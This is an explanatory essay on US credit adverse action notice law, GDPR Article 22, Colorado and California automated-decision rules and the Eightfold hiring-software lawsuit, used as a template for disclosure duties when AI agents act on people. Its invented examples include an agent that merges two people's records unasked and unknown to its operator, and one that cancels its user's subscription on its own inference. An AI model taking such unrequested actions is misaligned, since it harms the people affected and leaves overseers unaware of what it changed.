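# Adverse Action Notice Law as a Template for AI Agent Disclosure Duties

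## What an adverse action notice is and why AI agents raise the same question

An adverse action notice is the message a United States lender must send when it refuses someone credit, closes an account or worsens its terms. Insurers and employers who turn someone down because of a credit file must give them a similar notice. The recipient learns what happened, who decided, and where to check the information behind the decision. A lender must also give its main reasons or offer to give them. European data protection law and laws on official decisions contain related duties. Companies and private individuals now let AI systems send emails, move money and edit records with little supervision, which raises the broader question of when someone must tell a person what a system has done to that person's money, records or choices.

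### The refusal letter, item by item

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, publishes sample letters that lenders may copy. The fullest of them, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, is a form with these contents:

- The date, the applicant's name and address, the loan or account in question, and the action the lender took.
- The principal reasons. The lender ticks them on a list of 23, which includes "length of employment", "no credit file" and "bankruptcy", or writes in its own beside "other".
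- The name, address and telephone number of any consumer reporting agency whose report the lender used. (These companies, often called credit bureaus, compile files on people for lenders, insurers and employers.) A standard sentence adds that the agency took no part in the decision and cannot explain it.
- The applicant's rights against that agency: a free copy of the report on request within 60 days, and a way to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.
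- The credit score, if the lender used one, with its date, the range of possible scores and the key factors that pulled it down.
- A right to ask in writing about information that came from some other outside source, such as an affiliated company.
- The lender's contact details, a paragraph on the federal ban on credit discrimination, and the name of the agency that enforces the ban against this lender.

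The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* explains that a lender may leave the reasons out of the first letter and instead tell applicants that they have a right to a statement of reasons and how to get it. In the CFPB's sample of this shorter letter, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

The adverse action notice combines in a single form two disclosures from statutes that Congress passed several years apart for different purposes. The credit bureau's address comes from one statute and the list of reasons from the other.

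### Four bodies of law

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in October 1970 to give people some control over the files that others kept on them. One of its rules, in the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, applies to agencies that send employers damaging public records, such as arrests or tax liens. The agency must either tell the person when it sends the records, giving the recipient's name and address, or keep strict procedures to make sure that the records are complete and current. The rule behind refusal letters applies instead to those who use consumer reports. A consumer report is information about a person, compiled by a reporting agency, that others use to judge eligibility for credit, insurance, employment and similar purposes. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who takes adverse action wholly or partly because of such a report must tell the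 consumer so and identify the agency. At first, the notice had to include little more than the agency's name and address, so consumers knew which file to check but had to guess what in it had counted against them.

In May 1975, Representative Leonor Sullivan complained that many people who had been refused credit, ostensibly over a credit report, went to the bureau and found nothing adverse in their record, because the lender had never indicated which item counted. Her complaint is in the White House file on the bill that required lenders to explain refusals, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 had banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status but did not require such explanations. Sullivan proposed the requirement in a House committee, where it failed on an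 18 to 18 tie. The Senate included it in its own version of the bill, and House and Senate negotiators kept it and added that the reasons must be specific.

President Ford signed the bill in March 1976. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the duty took effect a year later, as did a ban on credit discrimination expanded to cover race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* points out that ECOA protects both businesses and consumers, but only when they seek credit, while the FCRA protects only consumers but also covers jobs and insurance.

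European law focuses on whether a machine made the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A French statute of 1978 already limited such decisions, and an EU directive of 1995 spread the rule across the Union. Under the GDPR, a company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 also require the company to disclose that it decides this way and to give meaningful information about the logic involved, both when it collects the data and again if the person asks.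 None of these articles requires an equivalent of the American letter, which goes out after each refusal even if the applicant doesn't know to ask for it.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats notice as part of that process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City welfare payments, the Court held that officials had to give recipients timely notice with reasons, and a hearing, before cutting off their payments. Since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies that deny a written application have also had to say so promptly and usually to state their grounds briefly. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. Private banks owe their customers no constitutional due process, so Congress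 had to pass a statute to create a duty to give notice in credit decisions.

### What notice is for

Supporters of these laws have claimed four purposes for notice: finding errors, discouraging discrimination, teaching people how to qualify, and making a challenge possible. A notice can serve one of these purposes well and another hardly at all, so it helps to consider them separately.

Errors were the most practical concern. In its January 1976 report, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds in the same file, the Senate banking committee pointed to lenders who act on wrong or incomplete information, and argued that a statement of reasons lets the applicant correct it. Lenders who already volunteered their reasons had found that applicants often corrected or completed their applications, and that the lender then made a profitable loan it would otherwise have turned away. The general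 counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs added a point that connected the two statutes and answered Sullivan's complaint: someone who knows the reason for a refusal can better judge whether the credit file is accurate.

The committee reasoned that lenders would be effectively deterred from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions." Unlike the other three purposes, this one can succeed even if no applicant reads the letter, because the pressure falls on the lender while it is still choosing its criteria. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites an officer at one creditor who described this effect on the people who build scoring models. When they pick a variable, they have to ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" The effect depends on the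 stated reason being the real one, since a lender that could tick any plausible box would feel very little of this pressure.

The committee also expected the notices to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". Its examples of reasons for denial were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. These reasons are not equally useful to applicants, who can pay down debt but can only wait out a short residence. O'Shaughnessy reports that some analysts think the notices have limited practical value because consumers can rarely act on them or use them easily.

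Reasons can help people challenge a decision. Sullivan wanted consumers to be able to judge whether a refusal was really based on their creditworthiness, and she thought giving reasons would also prevent needless lawsuits. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks ECOA and can dispute an entry with the credit bureau, but neither ECOA nor the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to reconsider an honest refusal. Enabling a challenge is a much more central purpose of notice in administrative law, because a welfare recipient cannot prepare for a hearing without knowing the office's case against them.

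The main objection in 1976 was cost. Critics in the House warned that corner shops would have to write letters whenever they refused to put a casual customer's purchase on the tab. The Senate committee partly agreed and decided against requiring automatic written reasons in every case, which is why lenders have the option of explaining only on request. The final Act also lets a lender that handles no more than 150 applications a year give its reasons orally. The consumer affairs counsel thought the concern was exaggerated, since nearly all of these lenders were already sending FCRA notices and could add the reasons at negligible expense. The committee expected a short checklist rather than a long personal letter, and one sample it printed offered six reasons and a line for "other".

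Much of that argument was about paperwork. Software can write and send a notice for almost nothing, so with AI systems the scarcer resource is probably the recipients' attention.

### AI agents, and three people they affect

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out sequences of actions through tools such as email, browsers or payment systems, with little human approval of each step. The EU's AI Act does not define the term, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note. They identify agents by what they do:

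- break a goal into smaller tasks and put them in order;
- call on outside software;
- carry out intermediate steps without asking a person each time;
- change things outside themselves, for instance by sending an email or altering a database;
- check the results and adjust the plan.

They regard the use of outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Agents range from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that run unattended from start to finish.

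An AI agent's power to change things matters most for a duty of notice. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot still decides whether to act on it, but an agent can act itself. Nannini and colleagues list typical agent tasks that include refunding customers, triggering payments on invoices, and ranking job applicants and drafting their rejection emails. Below, "intervention" means an act or deliberate omission by an AI agent that changes a person's options, records, money or treatment. Three invented people will illustrate the main situations in which interventions occur.

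Ana applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank's AI agent reads her application, orders a consumer report, compares her stated income with her account statements, and denies the loan. No employee looks at the file. The bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system on or for people. Ana is an affected person, meaning anyone whose position an intervention changes.

Ben has a personal agent with access to his email and his payment card. In one week it buys him a new printer, cancels a subscription he doesn't seem to use, and writes to his landlord about a leaking tap. Ben is the agent's user, the person it acts for. He is also an affected person, and so is the landlord, who may well believe that Ben wrote the message.

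A delivery company has told its AI agent to clear a backlog of returned parcels. While working through an address database that several firms share, the agent mistakes two entries for duplicates and merges them, mixing up Chloe's address and payment history with a stranger's. Chloe has never heard of the agent. Nobody asked for the merge, and quite possibly nobody at the company knows it happened.

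Congress designed the credit notice only for cases like Ana's. She asked an identifiable bank for something, and the bank refused. It has her address and a record of what it consulted, so it can fill in every line of the form. It may be hard to establish why the agent refused her, but the bank clearly owes her a letter.

An adverse action notice fits Ben's week poorly, because no one turned him down and the system that made the decisions was working for him. He needs a plain account of what the agent bought, cancelled and wrote in his name, not a list of reasons for refusal. His landlord might instead want to know that software wrote the email.

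The form's first line does not fit Chloe's case, because she applied for nothing. The FCRA's rule on public records comes a little closer, since it can require an agency to contact someone who never approached it. So does Article 14 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to inform people, with exceptions, when it obtains their personal data from another source. Both rules depend on the organisation knowing whose data it is using and how. The delivery company would first have to discover that its agent had merged two people's records, and then work out whose they were.

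## Which acts set off a duty to give notice

The bank owes Ana a letter because she asked for credit and it refused. Other notice laws apply when a credit file raises the price of someone's insurance, when software decides a case without human involvement, or when an official takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. The agent that merged Chloe's records caused damage without triggering any of these laws.

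### Refusals in credit law

Regulation B, the CFPB's rule for putting ECOA into practice, defines adverse action. A lender takes adverse action when it does any of the following:

- It refuses credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms that the applicant requested. The refusal doesn't count if the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it.
- It closes an account or worsens its terms, unless it treats all or nearly all accounts of that class the same way.
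- It turns down an application for a higher credit limit.

Under this definition, a bank owes no notice when it raises the interest rate on every card of one type, but according to the CFPB's official commentary, it does owe notice when it closes only its low-limit accounts.

The exclusions are broad. A lender doesn't have to send a notice when it acts on an account that is inactive or currently in default, or when it declines a card at checkout because the card has expired, the purchase exceeds the limit or the circumstances suggest fraud. It also doesn't have to send one when it refuses a kind of credit that it doesn't offer or that the law forbids. If an act fits both the definition and an exclusion, no notice is required.

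A refusal also triggers the duty only if there was an application, which Regulation B defines as a request made through the lender's procedures. Someone who phones to ask about interest rates has only made an inquiry. But if the lender evaluates information about the caller, decides to decline, and tells her so, the inquiry becomes an application and the lender owes her a notice. Under the CFPB commentary, this explicitly depends on how the lender responds, not on what the caller says.

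A bank that lets an agent answer customers' questions could easily owe a notice without knowing it. A clerk can learn to describe the lending policy and post a form, but an agent with access to the caller's account might also tell her that she wouldn't qualify, and the bank would then owe her a notice. If the agent instead steers her to another product and never mentions the loan, the bank probably owes her nothing under this rule.

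The FCRA uses ECOA's definition of adverse action for credit, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained in a rule on these notices. For insurance, the FCRA's definition covers a denial, a cancellation, a higher charge or worse coverage. For employment, it is much broader and covers any decision that adversely affects a current or prospective employee. But the FCRA requires notice only when the action is based at least partly on a consumer report. An employer that rejects a candidate based only on her own CV doesn't have to give her notice under the FCRA, even if it misread the CV.

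### Worse than what?

A refusal is easy to recognise, but judging whether a price is high requires another price to compare it with. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court settled which comparison to make when a credit report affects the cost of insurance.

The case joined claims against two car insurers, Safeco and GEICO. GEICO sold policies through four companies with different rates, and its computer used each applicant's credit score to help pick the company and the rate. Ajene Edo got a standard policy instead of a cheaper "preferred" one, and GEICO sent him no notice. It had found that he would have been offered the same policy with a "neutral" score, calculated without his credit history. Edo argued that GEICO should have compared his rate with the one he would have had with the best possible score.

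The Court first held that an initial price can be an "increase" even if the customer has never paid any other. It accepted the government's example of a petrol station that charges a disliked driver more than the posted price. The statute also requires that the increase be "based in whole or in part on" the credit report, which the Court read to mean that the price would have been lower without the report. The insurer therefore has to compare the price it charged with the price it would have charged the same person if it had ignored the report. Edo would have paid the same, so GEICO did not have to send him a notice.

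For example, an insurer might charge $800 to people with perfect credit and $1,000 when it ignores credit. Under this test, it must notify a customer who pays $1,100 but not one who pays $950, even though better credit would save her $150. Nor must it notify a customer who should get the $800 rate but pays $1,000 because of an error in her credit file. The Court acknowledged this last gap but accepted it. Only a minority of customers get the best rate, so using that rate as the baseline would require notices to nearly everyone else, and the Court wrote that "formalities tend to be ignored."

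At renewal, the insurer instead compares the new charge with the previous one. Otherwise, a customer whose rate never changed would receive the same notice every year.

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought that what a company did matters more than what it might have done. He pointed out that insurers choose their own neutral score and will often set it low, because people without a credit history tend to be poor risks. Most customers will then never learn that their credit reports cost them money. He also gave the extreme case of an insurer that turns away everyone who has no credit report. If that insurer ignored a customer's report, she would get no insurance, so any offer at any price counts as an improvement and the insurer never has to send a notice.

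Both sides were mostly guessing about how people behave. The majority conceded that it did not know how often errors would go unnoticed, and it offered no evidence that people ignore common notices. Stevens preferred to defer to the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court. The Solicitor General had drawn on the Federal Trade Commission's expertise to argue that consumers generally benefit from notices, however common they are. Congress had meanwhile chosen a different comparison for loans. A 2003 amendment to the FCRA usually requires a lender that uses a credit report to notify a borrower whose terms are materially worse than the best terms available to a substantial proportion of the lender's customers.

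### Entitlements and individual cases

When a government agency acts, the Constitution requires notice only if the agency is depriving someone of liberty or property. David Roth taught at a state university in Wisconsin on a one-year contract. The university told him that it would not rehire him and gave no reasons. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no constitutional right to reasons or a hearing, because nothing in his contract, state law or university policy gave him a legitimate claim to a second year. Credit law, by contrast, requires adverse action notices even though the typical recipient is an applicant with no entitlement to the loan.

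The agency must also be dealing with people individually. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city divided the cost of paving a street among the landowners' lots, and the Court held that the owners had a right to a hearing. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, the Court required no individual hearings when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. Justice Holmes reasoned that it is impractical to give everyone a say in a rule that covers more than a few people, and that they are protected instead by their power, direct or remote, over those who make the rule. Regulation B makes a similar distinction in its exception for changes to a whole class of accounts.

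An AI agent can blur the line between making a general rule and deciding an individual case within a single task. A benefits agency's agent might read the first hundred files, infer that claims with a certain gap in the paperwork usually fail, and then reject every later claim with that gap. The agent would be applying a general rule, as in *Bi-Metallic*, while also deciding individual claims, as in *Londoner*. Holmes's reason for doing without notice doesn't apply here, because voters cannot object to a rule that no official adopted and that may appear only in the agent's working notes.

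### How much of the decision the software makes

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A narrow reading of "solely" would let almost any company avoid the article by having an employee give final approval.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the details, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have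 no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had made no decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the score was low.

Two gaps in the judgment matter for agents. The Court did not define "strongly", and its case concerned a score that one company sent to another. Applying the same reasoning to a ranking that an employer's own agent makes for the employer's recruiter would extend the judgment, though in a natural way.

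California and Colorado have each written a general test for decision-making software, and both tests apply from January 1, 2027. California's is much narrower. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, its rules cover software that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Software does so when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

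- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves every recommendation on the screen fails this test, so that employee's approval does not exempt the business from giving notice. The California rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households.

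Colorado's test comes from SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act before that act took effect. The statute has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. The software need only "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, and the areas covered include those on California's list as well as insurance and essential government services. The detailed notice duty requires an adverse outcome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* lists two kinds. The first is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. The second is a price or other term that is materially worse than similarly situated people receive and reasonably likely to materially limit access. For prices, Colorado therefore compares a person with their peers, whereas *Safeco* compared Edo's price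 with what he would have been offered if his credit report had not been considered.

The software must also "materially influence" the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that, under the statute, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a negligible one) and must affect the outcome. It can do so by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made. The law doesn't cover a tool used only to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the proposed rules also exclude advertising, search and customer-service triage, among other uses.

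### Colorado's disputed presumption

It is often hard to find out whether an output influenced a human decision, because the only witness is the person who decided. The Colorado Department of Law therefore proposed a presumption in August 2026. It would presume material influence when an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation

- is about the person concerned;
- reached the decision-maker, or screened the information that did;
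- agrees with the final decision.

The deployer could then rebut the presumption with evidence.

The department also asked the public to choose between two meanings of "de minimis". The stricter proposal would treat only a trifling or incidental factor as negligible. The looser one would treat any factor as negligible unless it was substantial, so a deployer could avoid the duty by showing that independent information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw (2026), who commented for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the department adopted the looser meaning in an interim draft of October 6 and kept the presumption as Rule 6.1. A deployer can rebut the presumption with an independent review of substantial information, a consistently applied hard cut-off, or other evidence from the time of the decision.

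Business groups still object. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it," because it applies even when a trained reviewer studies a file and independently reaches the same answer as the software. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) wanted the state to recognise that software does not materially influence a decision when it only sorts files for a person to review. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's.

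The point about correlation is right, since accurate software and a careful reviewer will agree most of the time. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the rejected applicant has none. The employer can keep a record of what the reviewer read and of any view the reviewer noted before seeing the score.

Hard cut-offs are more difficult. In September the lenders' association AFSA (2026) asked the department to let lenders rebut the presumption with documented, consistently applied rules, such as a minimum credit score. It reasoned that software that follows such a rule replicates a manual decision more efficiently. The interim draft appears to grant the request. Crenshaw wants to go further and exempt from the law all tools that apply criteria people set in advance. AFSA's reasoning makes sense if a lender wrote the rule years ago and would otherwise apply it by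 hand. It fails if an agent invented the cut-off during the task, because there was no manual decision to replicate. A workable exception would have to require proof that a person set the rule beforehand.

Civil-society groups, by contrast, criticised the draft as too weak. At the hearing on October 26, Kara Williams of the privacy organisation EPIC testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". In written comments filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, EPIC nevertheless welcomed the rules as a positive step.

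The final rules had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, although the attorney general has to adopt them before January 1. Enforcement will probably start after that date. The AI company xAI sued in April over the 2024 act, and a federal judge temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it. The order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any law passed in the same session to replace the act, including SB 26-189. The bar lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules to make that request, so rules adopted in late December could leave enforcement suspended well into 2027. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended. Consumers cannot enforce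 the statute themselves, because only the attorney general can. Unless a court blocks the law, Colorado companies will have to send these notices from January 1, but nobody will yet be able to penalise them for failing to do so.

### One day's job applications, counted six ways

An invented example shows how much these tests differ. A company's hiring agent receives 1,000 applications. It rejects 600 because they fall below a cut-off it set itself, ranks 300 for a recruiter, and passes 100 straight to an interview. The recruiter interviews the top 50 on the ranked list and rejects the other 250, which makes 850 rejections in all. The agent uses only the applicants' own CVs. The comparison assumes that each law covers the company.

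| Test | Rejections covered | Individual notices owed after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | None, since nobody applied for credit | 0 |
| FCRA | None, since the agent used no consumer report | 0 |
| Constitutional due process | None, even if the employer is a public body, since applicants have no entitlement to the job | 0 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 600, or 850 if the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking | 0 |
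| California | 600, or 850 if the recruiter's review fails the human involvement test | 0 |
| Colorado | 600, or up to 850 if the employer cannot rebut the presumption | 600 to 850 |

The figures for Europe and California are zero because their rules impose a different kind of duty. The company would tell all 1,000 people about the software when it collects their data and answer those who later ask about it. Colorado also requires advance notice, which can be a prominent public notice, and requires an individual disclosure after an adverse outcome.

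Small changes in the facts would change these counts a lot. If the company had bought a background report on every applicant, and the reports had decided 40 of the rejections, it would owe 40 FCRA notices under *Safeco*'s reading of "based on", and none to the 810 people it would have rejected anyway. If all 600 early rejections had followed a written company rule, such as a required nursing licence, Colorado's exception for hard cut-offs might remove all 600 from the count.

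Whether the company owes notice to the 250 applicants depends on how the recruiter worked. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* advises employers that the presumption would apply when a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. If she read all 300 CVs and can show it, the company has a good rebuttal. If she stopped reading at number 60, it has a rebuttal for perhaps ten of the people she turned down.

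### Small steps and options never shown

The example is also simpler than most agents' work because it has a visible moment of rejection. An agent may take several hundred steps to process a batch of applications. It picks search terms, opens some attachments and skips others, summarizes each CV in two lines, and decides what to check further. It might fail to open one candidate's professional certificate, carry on without it, and give her a low score forty steps later. The failure to open the file would have determined her outcome, but no law discussed here would treat it as a decision.

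If every step required a notice, people would get so many that they would ignore them like junk mail, as the *Safeco* majority feared. If only the final result required one, the candidate might look for the problem in the wrong place, since she would learn that her qualifications fell short and not that a file failed to open. Colorado's exclusion for summarising tools makes this worse, because a two-line summary can determine what a recruiter thinks of someone. An agent that summarises and also ranks doesn't "solely" summarise, so the exclusion shouldn't cover it. But a company could give the two jobs to separate tools and argue that the summariser falls outside the law.

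Causation is also harder to establish when several steps contribute to a decision. Suppose the agent skipped the certificate and also misread the candidate's dates of employment, and either mistake alone would have led to her rejection. Correcting only one would not have changed the outcome, so neither was a necessary condition of the rejection. Under a test applied to each step separately, neither mistake would count as a cause.

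When an agent never shows someone an option, that person has no refusal to ask about. Ana's bank might offer five car loans while its agent presents only the two most profitable. Ben's agent might search two shops and miss a cheaper printer in a third. Regulation B would not help Ana unless she had applied for one of the loans the agent left out. Colorado's draft presumption comes closest to covering these cases, since it applies to an output that "constrains an option set". But Ana would still have to show an adverse outcome, and the exclusions for advertising and search probably rule out many of the cases where people never learn what they missed.

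### The Safeco baseline as a trigger for agents

One could adapt *Safeco* into a general rule that requires notice when an agent's intervention leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. The rule is attractive because it covers cases with no application or single moment of decision, and it excludes the many steps that harm nobody. If applied to the agent's work as a whole, it also covers the candidate who was rejected because of two separate mistakes.

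The difficulty is working out what would have happened otherwise. GEICO could put a neutral score into its system and see the new result. An employer can similarly change one input, such as by restoring the missing certificate, and run the agent again. But an agent may take a different path each time it runs. The candidate might get an interview in seven out of ten reruns with the certificate and in one out of ten without it. Those results would be good evidence that the certificate mattered, but they show a difference in probability, and a regulator would have to decide how large a difference requires a notice.

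Removing the whole agent is harder still, because nobody knows what the recruiter would have done with 1,000 unsorted CVs. She might have read the first hundred and rejected the rest. Stevens's objection about the baseline has more force here than it had against insurers. A company could argue that it could never have processed so many applications by hand, so most candidates would have had no chance without the agent, and the agent made none of them worse off. This argument parallels his example of an insurer that turns away everyone without a credit report. To rule it out, a regulator would have to set the baseline. It could, for instance, ask what a competent employee would have decided on the same file under the company's written criteria.

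The renewal baseline from the same judgment looks more useful for much of what agents do. Under it, the insurer compares the new charge with the old one and doesn't have to work out what it would have charged without the credit report. Chloe's address and payment history were correct until the delivery company's agent merged her entry with a stranger's. Ben had a subscription on Monday and none on Tuesday. A company could detect changes like these from an action log, a record that the surrounding software keeps of what an agent received, did and changed. The company would still need a threshold for importance, because otherwise it would have to notify Chloe even when an agent corrected the spelling of her street.

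A before-and-after comparison cannot help first-time applicants, who had no existing benefit to lose, or people with options they never saw. A company can set the baseline in advance for some of those unseen options. Ana's bank knows which of its five loans she qualifies for, so it can compare that list with the two loans the agent showed her. Ben's agent searched the open web for printers, so there is no such list to compare with its results.

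## Who must give the notice and who must receive it

When a bank refuses Ana a car loan, the credit bureau that sold it her file and the software firm that built its agent may also have contributed to the refusal. Credit law requires the bank to notify her. The bureau must respond once she contacts it, and the software firm usually has no duty to her.

### How credit law divides the work

The bureau could hardly write the letter that the FCRA requires, because it often never learns what the lender did with the report. The bureau's own duties begin when the applicant uses the address in the lender's letter to request her file or dispute an entry. Companies that regularly supply data to bureaus must correct any errors they discover in it.

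Regulation B places the duty on the "creditor", a term that covers anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet* (2004), a car dealer had looked at a customer's credit report and decided not to send her application to any lender. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the dealer was a creditor and owed her a notice, even though no lender had refused her.

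Section 1002.9(g) of Regulation B allows a single notice to cover several lenders when a third party submits an application to all of them. The notice must name each lender and, if it gives reasons, show which lender each reason came from. If the applicant accepts one of the offers, the other lenders owe her no notice. That exception made sense when a broker tried three or four banks. A personal AI agent could apply to forty lenders for Ana in a minute, and if she accepted the only offer, at a high rate, the other thirty-nine would not have to tell her why they had refused her.

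A lender may pay another company to send its letters. According to the CFPB's commentary, it isn't liable for that company's mistakes if it supplied the right information on time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent errors. Regulation B has no matching protection for a lender whose vendor won't explain a model. This is harsh on small lenders with little bargaining power, but the alternative is worse. The lender chose the vendor and can demand access to records in the contract, while the applicant has no contract with the vendor and probably doesn't know its name. Only the lender can reconsider the loan. And if the duty followed the model, a bank could get rid of it by buying software. (European law can add a party further up the chain, as it did with the scoring agency in the *SCHUFA* case.)

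### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A software vendor owes duties under the FCRA if it is a consumer reporting agency. Two job applicants are trying to establish in court that Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software, is one. Erin Kistler applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs in December 2025 through links that contained Eightfold's web address, and she got no interview. In January 2026 she and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, but not the employers, in a California state court.

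Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes how the software calculates its "Match Score". The software compares the skills and job titles in an application with those the employer wants, predicts the candidate's future titles, and measures her resemblance to the hiring manager and to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes then turns these comparisons into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs allege that recruiters typically review only high-scoring candidates.

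The plaintiffs' argument rests on two definitions in the FCRA. A consumer report need not concern debts, and can bear on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". A reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to furnish such reports to third parties. The word "or" helps the plaintiffs because a company that scores people evaluates information about them even if it gathers none.

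Eightfold answers that it is a software company. In its motion to dismiss, it argues that employers build the product into their own systems and use it internally to analyse what applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The two sides disagree about the facts as well as the law on the dossiers. Kistler and Bhaumik cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they read as confirming that the platform takes in professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other sites. The policy is decent evidence of what the platform can do, but so far they allege only "upon information and belief" that this happened to Kistler.

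The plaintiffs also rely on a 2024 circular in which the CFPB explained that a developer could count as assembling or evaluating information if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including the developer's other customers. But the CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025, as FindLaw reports, so the court must read the statute without it. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the responsibility of developers is a question for legislators. This objection has some force on remedies, since Congress designed the FCRA's procedures around files, not predictions. It has less force on coverage, because Congress chose broad words that judges have to apply.

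The case has since moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it in late April as still at the pleading stage. The court has apparently not yet ruled on the motion to dismiss, so it has not decided whether a match score is a consumer report.

If the claim succeeds, both the vendor and its customers will have new duties, which the law firm ZwillGen lists in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). Vendors could have to obtain certifications from employers that they follow the FCRA, keep reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", and investigate disputes. Employers could have to get each applicant's permission on a separate form and send notices both before and after a rejection. In the earlier example of 1,000 job applications, the FCRA required no notices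 because the agent used only the applicants' CVs. If an outside vendor ran that agent and the court held that evaluating CVs for a fee is enough, the employer could have to send as many as 850 notices. The FCRA sets damages for wilful violations at $100 to $1,000 each, so one wilful violation per applicant would expose the vendor to damages of between $100,000 and $1 million.

If the claim fails, the effect on other vendors will depend on the grounds. If the court rules that Eightfold gathered no outside data, the FCRA could still apply to a vendor whose agent searches the web for each candidate. If it rules that software inside an employer's systems doesn't "furnish" anything to a third party, vendors could avoid the statute by running the same agent in the customer's account. Even a win for the plaintiffs would leave a related gap. In 1970 an employer who wanted a dossier on an applicant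 generally had to buy one, and the FCRA regulates the seller. An employer can now have its own agent compile the dossier in a few minutes, which leaves no seller for the statute to regulate.

Vendors can also face liability as their customers' "agents", in the older legal sense of someone acting with another's authority. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in the same federal district, the judge allowed claims against the hiring-software company Workday to proceed in July 2024. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. *Mobley* creates no duty to send notices, but it puts vendors in an awkward position, because the more a vendor insists that its software is just part of the employer's own decision-making,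 the easier it is to argue that the employer delegated the decision to it.

### What the developer tells the deployer

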